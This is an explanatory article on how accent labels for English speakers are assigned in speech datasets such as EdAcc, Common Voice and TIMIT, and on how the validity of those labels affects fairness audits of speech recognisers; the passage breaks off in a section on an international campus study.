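# The validity of accent labels for English speakers in fairness audits

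## What an accent label is and how researchers assign one

An accent label is a short description of how a person pronounces a language, such as "Scottish" or "Indian English", stored with that person's recordings in a speech dataset. In some datasets, speakers supply their own labels. In others, a researcher infers the label from the speaker's country, first language or childhood home, or a listener or computer program assigns it based on the recordings.

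These labels matter because speech technology serves some people worse than others. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, reports that speech recognisers often make more errors for speakers of stigmatised varieties such as African American English. Researchers look for such differences by running fairness audits, which test whether a system performs equally well for different groups of speakers. Most studies form these groups using the speaker information that comes with the dataset, according to *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025). Any problems with the accent labels therefore carry over into the audit. If a company learns that its product fails "African" speakers twice as often as "British" ones, it still needs to know who was in each group and how the researchers assigned them.

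### Accent, dialect and variety

Linguists use the word "accent" more narrowly than most people do. *Everyone has an accent* (Markl and Lai, 2023) gives the textbook distinction, in which accent covers pronunciation, including rhythm and intonation, while dialect also includes grammar and vocabulary. "Variety" is the neutral word for any form of a language. The line between accent and dialect is not always clear, since most regional varieties in Britain also differ from the standard in some words and constructions. But many people use standard grammar with their local pronunciation. A Glaswegian reading a newspaper aloud, for example, uses a standard dialect with a Glasgow accent.

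Having every speaker in an audit read the same text removes differences in vocabulary and grammar, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the voice. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) recommend using the same text to study acoustic effects alone, but warn that it gives a poor estimate of real-life bias if the groups normally use different words.

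A first language (L1) is one that a person acquires in early childhood, and a second language (L2) is one learned later. According to Leeds Beckett University (2021), people usually acquire first-language speech before the age of six and learn a second language around the onset of puberty, though researchers still argue about the timing. It also notes that most people have more than one first language. A first language shapes a person's accent in later ones because learners carry over its sounds and their habitual ways of moving the tongue and lips. But Markl and Lai point out that L2 speakers who share a first language still sound very different from one another, partly because they also pick up local features from wherever they learn and use the new language.

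An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, so all speech has one and "unaccented" has no linguistic meaning. In everyday use, the word refers to the standard variety or to whatever the listener is used to. Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024) observe in *Speaking of accent* that listeners mainly notice an accent when it does not match one they understand fluently, so the word describes the relation between speaker and listener at least as much as it describes the speaker. It is also uninformative in a research paper, because a reader in Mumbai cannot tell whether "unaccented English" means the English of Ohio or of Surrey.

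Accents carry social meaning. Speakers know, for example, that Received Pronunciation suggests the British upper class and Scouse suggests Liverpool. Markl and Lai conclude that accents are as much about identity as about pronunciation, which limits how definitively anyone can label them. *Beyond Utterance-Level Speaker Similarity* (2026), a paper on judging synthetic speech, defines an accent as a pattern of pronunciation used by an individual speaker or, more generally, by a community or social group. A dataset label refers to the community's pattern, which can differ greatly from the individual's pattern in the recording.

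### Word error rate and the error gap

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the task of transcribing spoken words into writing, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) put it in *Speech and Language Processing*. Researchers usually score it by word error rate (WER). They line the system's transcript up against a correct one and count the mistakes:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of wrong words (substitutions), $D$ the number of missing words (deletions), $I$ the number of added words (insertions), and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript. TIMIT, a corpus of read American English, includes the sentence "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year." All 630 speakers read it because the designers meant it to bring out dialect differences, according to NIST's guide to the recordings, *The DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus (TIMIT)*.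 If a recogniser returns "She had a dark suit in greasy water all the year", it has one wrong word ("a" for "your"), one missing ("wash") and one added ("the"), so WER is 3/11, or about 27%. WER can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

The formula assumes that the transcript it uses as the answer key is correct, and a person usually wrote that transcript. If that person misheard an unfamiliar accent, the formula can count words the recogniser got right as errors. Researchers seldom report enough for readers to check this. Of the 22 papers that Prinos and colleagues read, 13 never mention a listener, and only one describes the accent of anybody who labelled speech data.

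To score a group, Herron and colleagues recommend averaging within each speaker first and then across speakers:

$$\text{WER}(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{s \in G}\left(\frac{1}{|U_s|}\sum_{u \in U_s}\text{WER}(u)\right)$$

where $G$ is the set of speakers who share a label and $U_s$ is the set of recordings by speaker $s$. Without the inner average, one person with 500 recordings could outweigh forty people with ten each. The error gap between two groups is then the difference $\text{WER}(G_1) - \text{WER}(G_2)$.

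In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) ran three speech recognisers on the Speech Accent Archive, in which everyone reads the same English passage. HuBERT's word error rate was 12.0% for native Spanish speakers and 3.3% for native English speakers, a gap of 8.7 percentage points. The gap was 2.7 points with Whisper and 11.0 with Wav2Vec2. The Spanish group had only 36 people.

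The size of a gap also depends on the comparison group. Some researchers use the group with the lowest error, and others use a "norm" group. Patel and colleagues trained a Dutch recogniser that got 57.2% of words wrong when non-native adults read aloud. The gap is 35.7 points when measured against native teenagers, the best of the groups studied, and 47.7 points when measured against native adults, whom the researchers treat as the norm. Labels therefore affect the gap by determining both who is in the group under scrutiny and who is in the comparison group.

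### Comparing groups and balancing data

Researchers use accent labels to balance datasets as well as to measure gaps. Balancing means choosing or weighting recordings so that each speaker group is adequately represented. The Linguistic Data Consortium's catalogue entry for TIMIT, *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus*, lists training and test subsets balanced for dialect. The core test set has 24 speakers, with two men and one woman from each of eight dialect regions. Developers of newer systems balance their data on a larger scale. Tseng, Quamer and colleagues (2026), in *AccentCL*, a program that classifies English accents, cap each speaker at 50 recordings and each accent group at 50,000, and they sample across datasets so that a few speakers or one large dataset cannot dominate.

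TIMIT is also an early example of a dataset whose labelling rule doesn't fit people who move. NIST defines a speaker's dialect region as the part of the United States where they lived during childhood. Seven of the eight regions are places. The eighth, "Army Brat (moved around)", holds 33 of the 630 speakers, who share only the fact that they didn't grow up in one place. In the core test set, this group has the same weight as New York City. The geographic divisions also have little support. Byrd (1992) could find no statement from the designers explaining why they chose them. NIST cites a 1982 linguistics textbook for the boundaries but concedes that nobody knows the western ones with any confidence.

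Accent labels need to be more accurate for auditing a system than for balancing a sample. Someone balancing a sample wants it to cover the range of pronunciations the system will encounter, and rough or even partly wrong labels may be good enough for that. An auditor who reports that a system fails Nigerian speakers is making a claim about those speakers, so the group labelled Nigerian has to contain them.

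### Labels as measurements

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought social scientists' vocabulary for this problem into research on algorithmic fairness. They distinguish a construct, the abstract thing researchers want to measure, from its operationalisation, the procedure that represents it as a number or category. For example, income can stand for socioeconomic status, but it misrepresents the status of a wealthy artist with no salary. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is a matter of degree, which researchers have to argue for with several kinds of evidence.

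Two of their examples apply fairly well to accents. People on dating websites overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more than women, so the error in a self-report can depend on the person's group. In the other example, American health programmes used patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients had cost less in the past than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. The cost figures could be accurate and still not measure need.

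Jacobs and Wallach describe one kind of reliability and seven aspects of validity. For accent labels, three of these tests do most of the work:

- Test-retest reliability: does the same speaker get the same label on a second occasion, provided the accent itself has not changed in between?
- Convergent validity: does the label agree with other measures of accent, such as the judgement of listeners or measurements of vowels?
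- Predictive validity: does the label help to predict something that played no part in assigning it? In an audit, that means the recogniser's errors.

An accent label can be reliable, match other people's judgements, or predict a recogniser's errors without doing the other two. Suppose a man left Cork at four, grew up in Boston, and answers "Irish" every time anyone asks. His label is completely reliable, but listeners would probably disagree with it, and a recogniser would probably perform about as well on his speech as on that of his Boston classmates. Two researchers may also agree poorly on who counts as "non-native", yet the group that either of them assembles may well show a higher error rate. Repeating a biased question will not make the answers less biased, because the error is systematic. Systematic error harms validity, while random error mostly harms reliability, as *Neither Valid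 nor Reliable?* (2025) explains in applying the same framework to language models that grade other models' output.

Auditors care most about whether a label predicts errors, but this test is also the easiest to misread. If speakers with one label mostly recorded themselves on cheap phones in noisy rooms, the label would predict errors very well, even though accent might have little to do with them. Bourrel and colleagues note that recording conditions, speaking rate and sentence difficulty may all contribute to the gaps they report.

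Jacobs and Wallach warn that a measure's agreement with another, unvalidated measure gives a false sense of security. Vox-Profile, a speech benchmark that includes an automatic accent classifier, illustrates the problem. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes Vox-Profile's data as 11 open datasets with self-reported accents. If a classifier based on such data agrees with speakers' descriptions of their own accents, that is partly because both rely on self-report.

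All of this assumes that the researcher has said whether the label should measure pronunciation, community membership, or how foreign a voice sounds to some listener. When people understand a concept in several ways, Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to at least state which understanding they are using.

### What two literature reviews found

Mostly they do not state it. Prinos and colleagues took papers from 2022 that mention accent or dialect alongside speech recognition, in seven leading journals and conferences, and two people independently coded each one. After they set aside papers that did not really discuss the subject, 22 remained. None of the 22 defined accent or dialect. The reviewers then looked at how each paper divided its speakers:

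| Basis for grouping speakers | Papers (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Nationality or region | 10 |
| Native or non-native | 8 |
| First language | 4 |
| Race | 2 |
| None given | 2 |

The column adds up to more than 22 because some papers used more than one basis. Six papers treated one group as having no accent. Twenty had a default or standard accent, stated or implied, but 17 of those didn't specify which accent it was. Both papers that grouped speakers by race named only African American English and gave no racial name to the speech of white Americans.

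The sample is small, and only six of the papers are about making speech recognition robust to different accents. Others cover topics such as voice surveys and video captions. The counts are therefore better evidence of what the mainstream of the field takes for granted than of how a careful auditor works. The seven venues also exclude Interspeech, a major speech technology conference.

Markl and Lai searched that conference's papers from 2004 to 2022 for "accented" and read all 94 results. In 28 of them, the word referred to stress and pitch within a sentence. In the other 66, it usually meant "foreign", with 37 papers about second-language speakers, 15 about first-language varieties, and 14 about methods that could apply to either. Their account of the documentation is less negative than the one from 2022. Of the 66 papers, 40 gave phonetic detail about the variety or some demographic detail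 about the people involved, while 19 only named a variety or a dataset. Only 12 named the accent in the title.

Fifteen of the papers used accentedness ratings, in which listeners score second-language speakers, most often on a scale that begins at "no accent". One study gave listeners the labels "native" (with the US, the UK and Australia as examples) and "non-native" (Korean, Japanese, Philippine), and a separate set of grades for how Indian a speaker sounded, up to "very thick", so they could not classify a lifelong English speaker from Delhi as native.

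### One speaker under each rule

Tolu, an invented speaker, was born in Lagos and spoke Yoruba and English at home from the start. She moved to London at nine, went to school and university there, and now works in Toronto.

| Rule for assigning the label | Tolu's label |
|---|---|
| Country of birth | Nigerian |
| Place of schooling | British, English or London |
| Country of residence | Canadian |
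| Childhood region, as in TIMIT | Lagos, London or "moved around" |
| First language | Yoruba, English or both |
| Native or non-native | Native to some researchers, non-native to others |
| Race | Black |
| Her own description | Whatever she chooses to write |
| Judgement of a listener or classifier | Depends on who or what is judging, and on the recording |

Each of these labels follows from a fact about her or from somebody's honest judgement, but each puts her recordings into a different average. Under the first rule, her recordings are used to measure errors on Nigerian English. Under the third, they are used to measure errors on Canadian English, along with recordings of people who have never left Ontario. Under the racial rule, as the two papers from 2022 applied it, her only possible label would be African American English, which she has never spoken. Datasets such as Common Voice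 and EdAcc rely on what speakers report about themselves. This at least lets her choose her label, but it doesn't show whether she is describing her pronunciation or her family background.

### Practice in 2026

Newer papers mostly reuse existing datasets, so researchers also have to convert one team's labels into another's. Bourrel and colleagues have a single task called "native/accent". Its classes in Common Voice are England, the US, India and South Asia, Canada, and Australia, but in the Speech Accent Archive they are native languages. Tolu might count as English or Canadian in the first dataset and as a Yoruba speaker in the second. Bourrel and colleagues call their labels "operational groupings" and say they are not complete measurements of accent or linguistic background.

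Other papers mix the two principles within one list. *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT* (2026) starts from six first-language categories and adds British Isles and Singaporean English because those two had enough recordings. A Singaporean who grew up speaking Mandarin therefore fits two categories. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (2026) maps self-reported accents to the nearest of six first languages (Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Vietnamese), which include neither Yoruba nor English. *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) keeps the older division into native and non-native accents and uses a "standard English group" as its reference for the native ones.

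Researchers have a decent statistical reason to merge accent labels. By the formula of Herron and colleagues, detecting a gap of ten percentage points takes about 35 speakers per group if error rates within a group have a standard deviation of 15 points, and few datasets have that many speakers for every fine-grained accent. But a merged group may no longer mean much. Herron and colleagues mention the "Asian" category in the Sonos dataset, which combines speakers from southern and eastern Asian countries. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* treats everyone labelled "North America" as having a US accent, which would include a speaker who wrote "Canadian". *Quantifying Speaker Embedding Phonological Rule Interactions in Accented Speech Synthesis* (2026) uses a classifier with only three categories: North American English, British Isles English,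 and English spoken by people with other language backgrounds.

Tseng and colleagues defend merging labels most explicitly. They object that accent labels usually follow national borders, even though speech in the American South often differs more from speech in the Northeast than American speech does from Canadian. They therefore merge 16 labels into five regions: North America, the British Isles, Australasia, South Asia and Southeast Asia. This removes the doubtful line between the US and Canada, but it also puts the South and the Northeast into one group, which hides the larger difference. Even with only five categories, their classifier's output matches the assigned region only about 77% of the time, averaged across the regions, and we can't determine from that score alone whether the classifier is weak or the labels are doubtful. None of the five regions is in Africa, so a researcher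 using Tolu's recordings under this scheme would have to label her British or North American.

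## What speakers write when asked to name their accent

Asking speakers to describe their own accents gives them the most say over their labels, but their answers are hard to group. Two English datasets illustrate this, and both make the speakers' own words public. The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus (EdAcc) has only about 120 speakers but records each one's languages and past homes in detail. Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recordings by volunteers, has almost 100,000 speakers, with much less information about each.

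### EdAcc's questionnaire

Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues (2023), in *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*, recorded almost 40 hours of video calls between friends and acquaintances. They started with their own contacts, later recruited through an online freelancing site, and picked people to make the mix of linguistic backgrounds as wide as possible. The dataset therefore covers many kinds of speaker but doesn't show how common each kind is. Participants answered questions about:

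- their first languages (any acquired before the age of five) and second languages
- when they started learning English
- which language they mostly use at work, with friends and with family
- every place where they had lived for more than three years
- how long they had known the other person on the call, and whether the two of them usually speak English together
- their age, gender, ethnic background and education
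- how they would describe their own accent in English

The answers included more than 40 accents and 51 first languages.

The accent description is only one line in a longer profile. If Tolu wrote "British", anyone using the data could still see Yoruba and Lagos in her other answers and decide whether she belongs in a comparison. But the three-year rule leaves gaps. A child who spent two years at school in Dublin might pick up much of the local accent, and Dublin would not appear in the profile.

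### The linguist's edits

Forty accents are too many for 120 speakers if the aim is to compare groups, so a trained linguist standardised the descriptions. Sanabria and colleagues call the changes slight, but some go much further than others:

| Speaker's words | Normalised label | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "Scottish (Fife)" | Scottish English | Drops the local detail |
| "American accent" | US English | Changes little but the wording |
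| "fluent" | A local variety, inferred from the speaker's languages and past homes | Replaces the answer |

A speaker who writes "fluent" when asked to name their accent has described how well they speak English. The linguist then has to infer the accent from the rest of the questionnaire, much as a researcher might label people by country or first language. The resulting accent labels mix self-description with inference, so an auditor can't use the speakers' histories as an independent check on them.

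The original public release of EdAcc had only the speakers' own words. A later public copy also has the linguist's edited labels, so users can see and undo the edits. The development set has 31 two-person conversations. Its 62 speakers gave 50 different descriptions, which the linguist reduced to 25 labels. That is an average of about two and a half speakers per label, far too few to compare most of the groups. These counts exclude the test set, which has another 30 conversations with different speakers.

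The linguist's edits can remove information about a speaker's background, as in one conversation in the development set. One man described his accent as "English" and the other as "Trans-Atlantic". The linguist labelled them "Southern British English" and "Mainstream US English", and the first-language column has the same two entries. "English" is ambiguous, since it could mean the accent of England or just the language. "Trans-Atlantic" is harder to interpret. It might mean a mixture of British and American pronunciation, a life spent on both sides of the ocean, or the stagey accent of old Hollywood films, but the linguist's label reflects only the American part. Neither label mentions Ukraine, though the "Trans-Atlantic" speaker remembers dumplings from when he was there as the two men discuss foods they liked as children.

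The linguist may well have been right that the speaker sounds American. But anyone who sees only the normalised column would take him for a straightforward US speaker, which isn't how he described himself.

### "Impossible" labels and necessary groups

Many of EdAcc's speakers have lived in several places, only some speak English as a first language, and the names people give their accents are closely tied to identity. From this, Sanabria and colleagues conclude that "mapping any one speaker to any one clearly defined accent is impossible". But they also write that groups are important for finding specific problems in speech recognisers and for building a balanced dataset, and they group their own speakers to run an audit.

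These two positions contradict each other if a label has to be true of each person, but they are easier to reconcile if a group only has to be good enough for one comparison. If a recogniser does badly on people who call their accent Jamaican, that is worth knowing even if several of them have also lived in London or Toronto, provided the auditor reports this. But the auditor can't then treat "Jamaican" as a complete description of how each of them speaks, or assume that the recogniser will fail equally often on everyone else with the same label.

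Sanabria and colleagues suggest exploring automatic classification or clustering of accents in future versions. A classifier would still have to learn from labelled examples, so it would have the same problem. Clustering could start without labels, but somebody would have to decide how many clusters to use and what to call them.

### The 2023 audit

Sanabria and colleagues tested Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and a commercial recogniser from a company they do not name. The table compares word error rates on EdAcc's test set with those on clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a dataset of American English read aloud:

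| Recogniser | EdAcc | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 19.7% | 2.7% |
| Commercial system | 18.7% | 3.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 36.1% | 2.9% |

These differences are much too large for accent alone to explain. LibriSpeech has one person at a time reading a prepared text, while EdAcc has friends chatting, laughing and talking over each other on video calls.

Sanabria and colleagues could compute only one error rate per conversation because the call software saved both voices on a single audio track. To compare accents, they therefore used only the conversations in the development set where both people spoke the same variety. They chart nine varieties and report that every recogniser did worse on Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English than on South African, Ghanaian, Irish, Scottish, US and Southern British English. The differences were largest for wav2vec 2.0.

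This is weak evidence for any one variety. The development set has only 31 conversations, so even if all of them had qualified, there would have been fewer than four per variety on average. One pair of friends with a bad connection could noticeably change a group's result. The written discussion also lists Jamaican, Indonesian, Nigerian and Kenyan English as the varieties with high error rates, but the chart has no Indonesian or Kenyan group. The case is strongest for Jamaican and Nigerian English, the only two that appear in both.

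The audit also leaves out most of what makes EdAcc unusual. Sanabria and colleagues postponed any comparison of L2 speakers because these speakers differ in their first languages and in how, where and for how long they learned English, which are the differences the questionnaire was best suited to sort out. The same-variety rule also favours people whose friends talk like them. It would exclude the "English" and "Trans-Atlantic" pair and anyone else who called a friend from another country, and excluding them can itself change an error gap.

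In March 2023, the University of Edinburgh (2023) released a version that lets auditors score individual sentences, so they can now separate the two speakers in a call. The published comparison is best read as a result about three recognisers from 2023, tested on a small number of conversations.

### EdAcc's embedding plot

Sanabria and colleagues also looked for accent groups in the audio. They used another team's model, trained to distinguish 107 languages, because they reasoned that a speaker's first language often influences their English. The model converts each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for recordings that sound alike. The researchers averaged the embeddings of several recordings per speaker (100 according to the text, 10 according to the caption). They then plotted the averages in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar embeddings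 close together.

The plot shows speakers with EdAcc's six most common accents (Nigerian, Kenyan, Southern British, Irish, Vietnamese and Indian) and some LibriSpeech speakers. Except for a few outliers, the Vietnamese and Indian speakers form two clusters. Nigerian and Kenyan speakers lie close to each other, and EdAcc as a whole covers a wider area than LibriSpeech.

This is mildly encouraging for the labels, because the model put many people with the same label near each other without ever having seen the labels. Accent may not be the only reason, though. Two friends on a call share an audio track, so if they also share an accent label, the sound of the connection could put them close together on the plot. The distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot are also a poor guide to how different the groups are, and the researchers give no figure for how well the labels and clusters match. For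 judging the labels, the outliers would be the most interesting people to look up in the questionnaire, since they might have moved as children or the linguist might have misread their answers.

Other researchers have since used EdAcc's labels to label people who never described their accents. *Natural language guidance of high-fidelity text-to-speech with synthetic annotations* (2024) describes a classifier trained on EdAcc and two other datasets, which together cover 53 accents. The classifier gave the expected label to 86% of the recordings held back for testing. The researchers then ran it on more than 45,000 hours of audiobooks and spot-checked the output. They admit that putting discrete labels on accents is "an ill-formed task", but think that ignoring accent would be worse. That may be reasonable for their purpose of letting people request a voice with a particular accent. But an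 auditor who used those audiobook labels would be relying on predictions of what the narrators would have written.

### Common Voice's move to free text

Before Common Voice switched to free text, contributors who wanted to give an accent had to pick one from a fixed list. Mozilla's staff originally thought of accents mainly as places. In Common Voice's *Feedback needed*, an early consultation on the design, they ranked answers by how much each would help train Mozilla's speech recogniser. A city was the most useful, followed by a region, a country, "I don't know" and finally no answer. They proposed asking native speakers where their accent came from, and giving everyone else the extra option "My native language".

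Contributors quickly found people who would not fit the categories. One described people who grow up in several Arab countries, attend British or American boarding schools, and speak English for most of their youth. English isn't their native language, but most listeners would think it was. The same contributor mentioned Germans who speak Persian with a Gulf Arabic accent, and British passport holders who grew up abroad and sound partly Spanish, and asked, "Which boxes do they tick?" The contributor suggested dropping the division into native and non-native, and asking everybody what had influenced their accent, with room for several languages and places.

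Mozilla replied that people should assess themselves and leave the question blank if unsure. When another contributor suggested using birthplace, the staff answered that somebody may be born in one place and feel that their accent now comes from another. Self-assessment respects the speaker, but two people with the same history and pronunciation can give different answers.

Common Voice added the free-text field later. The Mozilla Foundation's *Languages and Common Voice* gives a planned date of December 2021, while Common Voice's *guidance for splinter datasets on mcv* (2023) dates the change to 2022. Contributors can now choose from the list, write their own description, or do both, and can give as many accents as they like. Mozilla made the change mostly to be more inclusive. Some contributors had felt marginalised by the accent tags, and anyone who wanted a new tag had to submit a change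 to the project's code. At the same time, Mozilla introduced a separate "variant" category for differences in vocabulary and grammar, so that "accent" could refer to pronunciation.

Common Voice only partly limits its accent question to pronunciation. It tells contributors that an accent is the way they pronounce words, and that the places they have lived and their other languages can shape it. It then adds, "You can share any information you feel is relevant here." A contributor who describes their personal history therefore follows the instructions as closely as one who describes their pronunciation.

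The list is still in use, but it omits large groups of speakers. The datasheet for the March 2026 release (Common Voice, 2026) gives 16 fixed options. One covers India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka and has 3,011 speakers, while another covers only the South Atlantic islands and has nine. The only African option covers South Africa, Zimbabwe and Namibia, so Tolu could choose "England English" or "Canadian English" but would have to write "Nigerian" herself. The list also has no option for speakers from mainland Europe or Latin America.

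A further 1,651 speakers are listed under "Other", which presumably includes most people who wrote their own description. They are fewer than 2% of all speakers but recorded 199,478 clips, almost as many as the 3,419 people under "England English". An auditor who keeps only the fixed options loses those recordings. At least three-quarters of speakers gave no accent, so any audit of Common Voice by accent covers only the minority who chose to answer.

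### What Common Voice contributors wrote

Reid and Williams (2023), in *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, studied the answers soon after the change. A preprint of their paper covers release 11 of the English data, in which 14,822 speakers had given an accent. The researchers merged different wordings of the same thing, such as about ten ways of writing "Midwestern United States", and split compound answers into parts. "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" became three items: "Indian", "Received Pronunciation" and "tinge". They ended up with 164 distinct accents, 16 from Mozilla's list and 148 that contributors had written, and sorted them by type:

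| Type of description | Number in release 11 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 112 | Midwestern United States, London, European |
| First or other language | 13 | non-native speaker, English as a second language |
| Register (style for a social setting) | 12 | academic, educated, formal |
| Strength | 10 | mild, little bit, heavy |
| Voice quality | 7 | sultry, sassy |
| Named accent | 6 | Received Pronunciation, Kiwi |
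| Phonetic detail | 5 | heavy consonants, pronounced r's |
| Mixed or variable | 4 | mix of accents, variable, International English |
| Uncertainty, or a physical change | 2 | |

The numbers add up to 171 rather than 164 because seven accents belong to two types. "Kiwi", for example, is a named accent and also refers to a country. Two figures in the preprint appear to be mistakes. It gives the ten strength descriptions as 0.61% of the total, but ten out of 164 is 6.1%. It also reports 861,134 unique speakers, which is very unlikely to be right because the much later 2026 release has 99,724.

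The published paper uses release 13, and its figures are better to quote. The count rises to 235 accents in the notes to Reid's *0.2*, the second version of the analysis code. Most of the new ones are places. Regions within countries rose from 44 to 76, and cities from 10 to 20. Reid also added four types: social class ("Middle Class"), generation ("Gen Z"), linguistic heritage (such as where the speaker grew up), and hybrid dialects (such as Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English). The scheme also worked on the Kiswahili data, according to Reid's *Common Voice and accent choice*, which announced the published paper.

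All of these figures count different descriptions and give little information about how many speakers used each one. In release 11, "Midwestern United States" was one of the more frequent write-in answers, with 17 speakers. "Sultry" and "sassy" came from one speaker each. A fairly small number of people supplied this wide range of answers, and most of the answers came from too few speakers for an auditor to form a group.

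Reid and Williams also counted how often accents appeared together in one speaker's answer. Release 11 had 297 such pairs and release 13 had 515. Many of these speakers were describing one accent more precisely, not reporting a mixed one. Somebody who wrote "England English", "Northern England" and "Northumbrian English" produced three pairs by naming three areas that lie inside one another. The pair "German" and "England English", which also appears in the data, is a much better sign of a mixed background. Software that counts both cases as "more than one accent" will fail to distinguish a lifelong Northumbrian from a migrant.

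Even a one-word answer can be ambiguous. Reid and Williams found that contributors who named a country usually named one with its own language, as in "German", "French" and "Polish", and note that they may have meant the language. A German speaker from Vienna could reasonably write "German", and an auditor looking for people from Germany would include her by mistake.

Several contributors wrote "European" (six), "Slavic" (six) or "Eastern European" (five), and most of them did not also name a country. Reid and Williams speculate that the region's history and current conflicts make some people reluctant to claim a national identity. That is possible, but the numbers are very small and there are more ordinary explanations. Someone who has lived in three European countries may have no better word, and someone else may have copied the style of Mozilla's list, which includes broad regions. Reid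 and Williams acknowledge that the list probably influences what people write, and that they could not test this without showing different versions of the page to different contributors.

For an audit, the main problem is that contributors described different things. One told Mozilla where they came from, another how strong their accent was, and another that English was their second language. An auditor can infer very little from the absence of any of these details. Eight people called themselves non-native speakers, but many others in the dataset must have learned English later in life without mentioning it. An auditor who compared those eight with everyone else would have non-native speakers in both groups.

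Reid and Williams suggest that Mozilla ask about region, first language and accent strength separately, with every question optional. This would make the answers much easier to compare, though they could still be wrong. Common Voice volunteers check that each recording matches its text, but nobody checks that the speaker has the accent they named.

### Turning free text into three groups

Researchers who use these answers have to sort them into groups. *Vox-Profile* (2025) uses a single scheme for several datasets, grouping some accents by the language family of the speaker's first language and Asian accents by region. A quicker method is to search each answer for certain words, as Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam (2026) did with release 17 of Common Voice in *You Have a Face for Radio*.

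Their study is about faces. They took 150 recordings, 50 each for Indian, UK and US accents, and combined every recording with 500 different faces to make 75,000 lip-synced videos. They then tested whether speech recognisers that also watch the speaker's mouth made more errors with some faces than with others. To assign the accents, they put all the labels in lower case and applied three rules:

- Indian: the label contains "india" and does not contain "united states" or "england english".
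- UK: the label contains "england english".
- US: the label contains "united states english".

Applying the rules to some possible answers shows where each speaker would go:

| Speaker's answer | Group |
|---|---|
| India and South Asia (India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka) | Indian |
| Indian with a tinge of an RP accent | Indian |
| Indian, England English | UK |
| Indian, United States English | US |
| Indian, Midwestern United States | None |
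| England English, United States English | UK and US |
| Nigerian, England English | UK |
| Scottish English | None |

The Indian group excludes people whose answers combine India with England or the United States. Most of them count as UK or US speakers instead, because the rules for those groups have no exclusions. Only an answer like "Indian, Midwestern United States" removes a speaker from the study's pool completely, since it contains "united states" but not "united states english". If Tolu named both of her countries, she would count as a UK speaker.

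Some group names are also broader or narrower than the groups themselves. A speaker from Lahore who picked Mozilla's South Asian option would count as Indian. The "UK" group is effectively England, because it includes Scottish or Welsh speakers only if they also name England English. A search for "india" would also match "Indiana", though there is no sign that this affected the study's recordings.

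These problems do little harm to the main result. Every face appears with the same 150 recordings, so an error in an accent label cannot explain why one face leads to more mistakes than another. The labels matter more when Nachesa and colleagues compare the accents themselves. They report that the systems transcribed US accents best, then UK, then Indian. With clean sound and no video, mWhisper-Flamingo fits that order, with error rates of 12.9%, 17.8% and 21.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash does not, with rates of 6.7% for the US group, 7.2% for the Indian group and 8.8% for the UK group. The margins of error run from three to seven points, so the order of the groups could easily change with a different set of 50 recordings, or with a different rule for who counts as Indian.

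## Field studies of identity, migration and several languages

Someone who tells Common Voice that their accent is "Indian, England English" might have one accent with features of both, switch between two accents depending on who is listening, or have moved from one to the other over the years. Sociolinguists have recorded speakers of each kind. They have also compared people's reports of their own pronunciation with recordings of it, and the two often differ.

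### First languages and later ones

According to the Speech Learning Model, a theory by the phonetician James Flege, the hardest sounds for learners to get right are those that are nearly the same in their first language and the new one, because learners tend to treat the two as one sound. A Dutch /s/, for example, is slightly duller than an English one because the tongue sits further back. A Dutch speaker who never learns the difference will use the same /s/ in both languages, which adds to their accent in English.

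Quené, Orr and van Leeuwen (2017), in *Phonetic similarity of /s/ in native and second language*, tested whether 25 Dutch students pronounced /s/ differently in English and Dutch. They attended University College Utrecht, where students live on campus for three years and use English as their common language. All 25 grew up speaking only Dutch and started learning English at 12 or later. The researchers measured each /s/ by its centre of gravity, which is higher for sharper sounds, and used only words that exist in both languages, such as "rest". The average was 5,778 Hz in English and 4,405 Hz in Dutch, and 22 of the 25 students already made the distinction when they arrived.

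After about nine months of speaking mostly English, the students' Dutch had become less consistent. Some used the sharper English /s/ in Dutch too, while others exaggerated the difference between the two. By the end of the third year, nearly all of them had settled on a distinct /s/ for each language. Their English /s/ was fairly stable throughout, so here the second language affected the first more than the first affected the second. However, the study measured only 538 sounds from 25 students across two languages and three recordings, an average of fewer than four per student per language in each recording.

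The results for the three students who did not make the distinction at first are more useful for assessing accent labels. These students had the same first language as the others, came from the same tier of the same school system, and had good grades in English. Nothing in their questionnaires explained why they differed. So even a detailed linguistic background profile can miss differences in how people with matching histories pronounce English.

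### Three years on an international campus

The students' recordings belong to a larger collection, which *D-LUCEA* (Orr and Quené, 2017) describes as more than 1,000 recordings from four yearly intakes, made over six years. *Longitudinal Changes in English Accents at UCU* (Quené and Orr, 2016) reports that about 60% of the speakers are native speakers of Dutch, 5% of English and 35% of other languages. The researchers expected everyone to move gradually towards a single campus accent mixing British, American and Dutch features.

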